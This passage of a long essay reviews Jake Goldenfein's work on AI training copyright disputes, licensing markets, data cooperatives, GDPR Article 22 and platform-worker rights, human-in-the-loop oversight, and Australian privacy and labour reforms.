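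Ross had made a version of the "data" argument. Its contractors turned headnotes into about 25,000 practice questions for the software, and its customers saw only passages from public court opinions. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the judges considered the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross and Westlaw both used headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free judgments, and the judges did not accept convenience as an excuse for using the headnotes. They found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

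The ruling therefore depended on what the product was for and whom it competed with, and the judges did not need to decide whether a headnote in a training dataset is content or data. They also stressed that Ross's system did not generate anything. Copyright lawyers nevertheless expect others to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in the pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

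### The Justice Department and the licensing market

The largest of those cases combines lawsuits by The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view in a private lawsuit but does not bind the judge. The department supported OpenAI on training and, like the AI industry, described the purpose of the copying as "to learn and act on statistical patterns in written text".

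They also made an openly economic argument. They wrote that a licensing requirement could give the largest technology companies an oligopoly, because only those companies might be able to pay the fees, and could also act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies" (quoted from the summary by ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). Walter calls the filing "an antitrust argument dressed as a copyright defense". The filing is good evidence for Goldenfein's claim that the doctrinal dispute is also about who may profit.

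The worry about cost has some basis, since at a tenth of a cent a word, a trillion words would cost $1 billion, which the largest companies could pay and most start-ups could not. But start-ups would still be at a disadvantage if training data were free. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) divides the data that AI companies use into their own data, licensed data, public data and AI-generated data, and argues that the four types reinforce one another to the advantage of established companies. A start-up with a right to train on public web pages would still lack Google's records of how people search.

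The government was not united behind the filing. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The Copyright Office had said in 2025 that some training might be fair use and some might not, and it had supported the theory of market harm that the Justice Department rejected.

The licensing market has kept growing. Princeton University Press made a licensing arrangement in August 2026. In a brief supporting the publishers, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, cites The New York Times's 2025 agreement with Amazon, Getty Images' agreement with the AI search company Perplexity, and deals between record labels and the AI companies Stability AI and Klay. The Alliance uses such deals as legal evidence, because if AI companies can buy licences, training without one deprives the owner of a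 sale, which a court may count as market harm. Each new deal could therefore make unlicensed training a little harder to defend.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag replies that the deals cover a tiny fraction of what the most advanced models need (*DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, 2026). He expects a market for concentrated, valuable sources such as Reddit, but not for the trillions of words and word fragments that companies gather from the wider web. His objection would hold even if each licence were cheap, because a company would have to deal with billions of separate rights.

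Goldenfein writes that very little in these licensing deals depends on whether the parties are trading content or data. This is true of the contracts, which grant access for training, but less true of the price. A company that needs permission to train will pay to avoid a lawsuit. If training is fair use, it has to pay only for what it can't easily get elsewhere, such as articles behind a paywall or a steady supply of new comments. An owner whose work is already free to read online would then have little to sell.

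### Whether copyright doctrine can settle the matter

Sag thinks existing law already permits most AI training. American courts have repeatedly let companies copy whole works for a technical purpose, in cases about search engines, plagiarism detection and reverse engineering, as long as the product did not ordinarily pass the authors' expression on to the public. Sag calls such copying "non-expressive use". If a model later produces a passage that copies someone's book, a court can deal with that output separately. This would avoid Goldenfein's puzzle, because a judge could accept that a dataset is full of expression and still permit a use that doesn't communicate it.

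Copyright owners also rely on existing doctrine but draw the opposite conclusion. The Copyright Alliance argues that fair use depends on the facts of each case, that training is not transformative, and that a transformative purpose would not be decisive. The Third Circuit considered the Ross dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

The rulings so far support Sag's side of this argument more than Goldenfein's essay would suggest. Goldenfein doubted that courts would ever decide the copyright questions coherently, but one can reconcile the California decisions with the Third Circuit's, because Anthropic and Meta trained general-purpose models while Ross copied a competitor's work to replace that competitor's product. The clearest disagreement is over whether large numbers of new, non-infringing works count as market harm, and judges can resolve that with ordinary legal reasoning.

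*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that US courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use by 5 November 2026. Both sides had asked for summary judgment in the OpenAI case. Even a clear ruling in that case may not give training datasets the single legal identity that each industry wants. Under the Third Circuit's approach, one developer could be allowed to use headnotes that another could not, depending on what each was building. A finding of fair use also would not require OpenAI to disclose its training data, and it would not entitle authors to a share when a publisher licenses their books.

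## Collective rights and other legal responses to automated systems

Goldenfein and his co-authors have proposed several ways for people to act together when they can do little alone, as when a company trains a model on an author's book or a platform automatically fines drivers. The broadest is in a 2021 conference paper he wrote with Sebastian Benthall, a research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute.

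### Members instead of users

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems*, Benthall and Goldenfein blame the weakness of digital regulation on its roots in liberalism. They describe liberalism as relying on private, autonomous individuals, a public market that coordinates them and, more recently, some equality guaranteed by the state. Regulators accordingly protect privacy, police markets and try to make AI fair. Benthall and Goldenfein consider these approaches largely incompatible with how companies use AI. In their abstract (*Paper session 3*, programme of the AI and ethics conference AIES, 2021), they explain that organisations use AI "to exceed the bounded rationality of individuals and each other".

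A borrower, for instance, might compare four loans, while the lender has seen how a million people responded to different offers. A clearer contract helps the borrower choose but barely narrows the gap in what they know. Benthall and Goldenfein argue that companies have used this kind of advantage to consolidate markets and build a hierarchy of control that mainly serves shareholders. In a joint talk, which Melbourne Law School advertised as *Data Science and the need for collective law and ethics*, they said that platforms have made individuals public and the market private. The advertising auctions fit this description because the platform studies the bidders closely, but they cannot see how it sets the reserve price.

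If law cannot restore the individual's position, the purpose of the organisation matters more. Benthall and Goldenfein conclude that an AI can be no more ethical than the purpose of the organisation running it. A regulator who makes a lender's model fairer does not change what the lender wants from it. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because law can make a company behave better than its purpose would suggest. The European ban on profiling children for advertising does this without requiring platforms to stop seeking profit.

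Benthall and Goldenfein look for other purposes in the science of artificial life, which studies how living systems organise and sustain themselves. They propose "data intermediaries", groups of people who use technology to pursue a purpose they have chosen together. Their example is an attention cooperative, which would have members rather than users and would control the data flowing to and from them. It would aim to govern its members' information environment rather than get them paid for their data.

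Suppose 5,000 people with diabetes form such a cooperative. They might vote to block advertisements for unproven treatments from their feeds, and to share their glucose readings with hospital researchers but not with insurers. Under data protection law, each of them would have to find the right settings on every service and keep checking them. On their conference poster, Benthall and Goldenfein do not specify how members would vote or what would happen to those who were outvoted, such as 2,000 members who wanted to share their readings with insurers in exchange for a discount.

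A platform could also refuse to deal with the cooperative, since nothing in the outline would require it to negotiate. Two later proposals try to address this. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, proposes a legal right to form associations that negotiate with technology companies over data collection and use. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) relies more on the companies' self-interest, arguing that bargaining would get them better and more varied information. That incentive is strongest for data a company can't get elsewhere. The diabetes cooperative might have such data, but a cooperative of ordinary social media users probably would not.

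Stanford HAI's *Data Cooperatives Could Give Us More Power Over Our Data* lists several practical problems that cooperatives also face, including tracking data after someone transfers it, making services compatible and persuading people to trust the intermediary. An attention cooperative would not have to price data because it would not sell any. It would still need a platform to open its feed to outside filters, and if it depended on a single platform for this, it might become reluctant to criticise that platform. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Beyond Ethical AI* project is studying what allows alternative AI organisations to resist this kind of capture. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, describe uses for data cooperatives in several industries, but they too are still laying the groundwork for a model that could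 grow large enough to compete.

### From works councils to data rights

*A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), by Damian Clifford, Goldenfein, Aitor Jiménez and Megan Richardson, argues that Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from automated decisions and also contains the beginnings of a right to take part in deciding how automated systems treat them. Clifford is a legal scholar at the Australian National University, and Jiménez and Richardson were Goldenfein's colleagues at the University of Melbourne.

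Clifford and colleagues trace the idea to German factories. The Weimar Constitution of 1919 provided for works councils, elected bodies that represent employees inside a business, and a law of 1920 gave them a role in working conditions, hiring and dismissal. Several countries in Western Europe adopted similar bodies after the Second World War. In 1989 a non-binding European charter provided that employers should inform and consult workers when introducing technology with major effects on their work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights later included both a right to consultation at work and a right to data protection, and they read Article 22 as a successor to both.

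Drivers whom platforms treat as independent contractors may fall outside employment law, but data protection law covers everyone whose data a company processes, whatever their contract says. A platform that relies on a contract or explicit consent to escape Article 22's ban must still let the worker obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Workers cannot sign these safeguards away in the terms of service.

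An individual right to an explanation would do less than social dialogue, because it only lets one person learn why the software reached a decision about them, usually afterwards. Mike (2026), a legal scholar, considers such explanations necessary for contesting a decision under Article 22 but insufficient without institutional safeguards such as genuine human oversight. Social dialogue would also let workers discuss the rule itself through representatives, preferably before the company applies it.

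### Fines at Ola

Clifford and colleagues test their reading on cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal brought against the ride companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. A British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that collects platform data to help workers bargain, supported the drivers. In March 2021 the district court rejected most of the drivers' arguments about automated decisions. It found that people were involved when Uber deactivated accounts, and that several of Ola's systems, including the one that allocated rides, either involved people or did not affect drivers significantly enough. But it held that Ola's system of penalties and deductions fell under Article 22, and ordered the company to explain the main criteria behind it.

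Suppose Ola's software deducts £4 whenever a trip takes much longer than predicted, and in one week it fines 120 drivers once each because a bridge was closed. A driver with a right to an explanation learns that the delay caused the fine, and one with a right to contest it can ask an Ola employee for a refund. If ten drivers do this and win, they recover £40, and the other 110 lose £440. If a union had already persuaded Ola to exclude closed roads from the rule, the 120 drivers would have kept the full £480, including those who would never have noticed the deduction.

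But Ola could consult workers and still keep the rule, because consultation does not require their agreement. Some works councils have stronger powers. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board to introduce technology for monitoring employees. *Opening the Black-Box in Private-Law Employment Relationships* critically reviews a Spanish law that gives works councils a right to information about the algorithms that affect their members. That right helps a council ask better questions, but an employer can answer them without changing anything.

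Individual drivers would still need their own remedies, because a union may reasonably spend its time on the bridge rule and neglect the one driver whom the software wrongly flags for fraud. Clifford and colleagues would keep individual rights but want people to use them together. They point out that the GDPR already lets a non-profit bring complaints on behalf of people who authorise it. Member states can also allow collective agreements to set more specific rules on employees' data. These provisions make collective action possible but do not oblige a company to negotiate, so the term "social dialogue" overstates what Article 22 itself guarantees.

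Courts and legislators have since moved in the direction Clifford and colleagues wanted. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a much wider view of automated decisions than the district court had. It held that Uber and Ola made such decisions when they assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers, scored them for fraud or deactivated their accounts. Clifford and colleagues had also hoped that a proposed EU directive on platform work would help, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Adams-Prassl (2025), an Oxford labour lawyer, wrote that the directive included several elements of his own team's blueprint for regulating algorithms at work. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how it works.

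The version that Clifford and colleagues analysed covered decisions that software supported but did not make, which made it harder for a platform to avoid the rules by having a person approve everything. It also required large platforms to pay for an expert to advise the workers. But only workers with an employment relationship had the right to consultation, and Clifford and colleagues thought Article 22 would have to protect the rest. They noted that the version did not address software that continually adjusts each worker's pay, and they worried that consultation might only "smooth over the antagonisms" between platforms and workers.

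They would eventually extend the right to everyone subject to important automated decisions. EU consumer law already requires traders to disclose when software has personalised a price, and Clifford and colleagues expect more such provisions. It is harder to see how the right would work outside the workplace. Drivers share a company and often a union, while people refused a loan by a bank's software do not know one another and may never deal with the bank again. A consumer organisation could sue for them, but someone would have to decide which organisation should represent them in continuing negotiations and who would pay it.

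### Which human is in the loop

Platforms often point to a human in the loop, a person placed in an automated process to review, approve or correct its outputs. Goldenfein uses the subtitle of *Lost in the Loop* (2026), a chapter highlighted on his University of Melbourne page, to ask who this person is.

Article 22 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. This wording suggests that the person who intervenes will usually be someone the company has chosen and trained and can dismiss. An Ola driver can try to persuade this person but has no say in who it is. Social dialogue would bring in a representative who answers to the drivers.

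Lawmakers also want human reviewers for different purposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several in *Humans in the Loop*, including correcting errors, giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity and taking the blame. These roles require different people and working conditions. Someone who corrects errors in medical scans needs expertise and time, but a company can assign almost anyone to a role meant only to take the blame.

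The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering exercise of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness and assume that the strengths of each will simply combine. In practice a tired reviewer may approve whatever the software recommends, or overrule it when it is right. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, including the reviewer's workload, training and authority.

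In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to distinguish three ways of involving a human in an automated system. In the bail office from the earlier example, an officer might watch the risk scores without affecting them. The software might instead reduce Dana's file to one question, such as "Detain?", and adopt the officer's answer. Or the officer and the software might exchange information throughout, with each answer shaping the next question. All three offices could say they had a human in the loop. In the second, the officer makes the final choice and may carry the legal responsibility for it, even though the software determined the question and what was left out.

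European law gives limited guidance on which arrangement to use. The EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both the GDPR and the AI Act neglect the quality of oversight and the overseers' place in an organisation's governance.

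Adams-Prassl goes further and asks whether a right to a human decision should exist at all. People also make biased and careless decisions, and a brief conversation with an official may do little for anyone's dignity. One alternative is to involve people before the software is used, after it produces a decision, and in supervising the whole system. The Bunnings stores show why it matters to involve people before the software is used. An employee checked each match the facial recognition software produced but had no part in deciding whether to scan every shopper's face.

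### What Australia has done

Goldenfein and colleagues at the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society have also advised the Australian government. In 2023 the centre responded to a federal discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including human oversight and a process for affected people to challenge outcomes. Its National AI Plan, released in December 2025, relied mainly on existing laws instead.

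In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into AI in the public sector, summarised on APO's *Jake Goldenfein* page, the group argued that government should set an example of safe and responsible use. Since September 2024 most federal agencies have had to name an official accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it, which meets part of the group's request. The government has been slower to change the law on automated decisions, despite its own costly Robodebt scheme, which used income averaging to claim unlawful debts from welfare recipients. In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024.

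The group's 2025 submission responded to an interim report by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. Goldenfein's co-signatories included the legal scholars Kimberlee Weatherall and Nicolas Suzor. The group doubted the productivity gains the Commission expected from AI. It also addressed the Commission's interest in outcomes-based privacy regulation, which sets results for companies to achieve instead of prescribing steps such as notices and consent forms. Such regulation could reduce the reliance on consent that Goldenfein and McGuigan criticise. It could also give companies more freedom to decide what counts as a good outcome, so its effectiveness would depend heavily on whether the regulator could check the results.

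The main change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. From then, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when they use personal information in software that makes, or substantially contributes to, decisions likely to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. They must list the kinds of information and decisions involved. The duty is wider than Article 22 in one respect, because a company cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

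The new duty gives the affected person much less, however. A driver in Sydney could learn from a privacy policy that a platform uses ratings and location data to help decide whom to suspend. But the policy would not have to include the reason for that driver's suspension, and the duty includes no right to human review. It also relies on people reading privacy policies, which is the central weakness of the notice-and-choice system. The same reforms gave individuals a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which began in June 2025. But this right covers only intrusions into private life and misuses of information that are serious and either intentional or reckless, and an unfair score will often be neither.

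The suspended driver has a better chance under labour law. Since February 2025, many Australian platform workers have been able to ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to reverse an unfair deactivation. The same reforms let unions make collective agreements with platforms, although a platform can decline to make one. This comes closer to social dialogue than anything in Australian privacy law.
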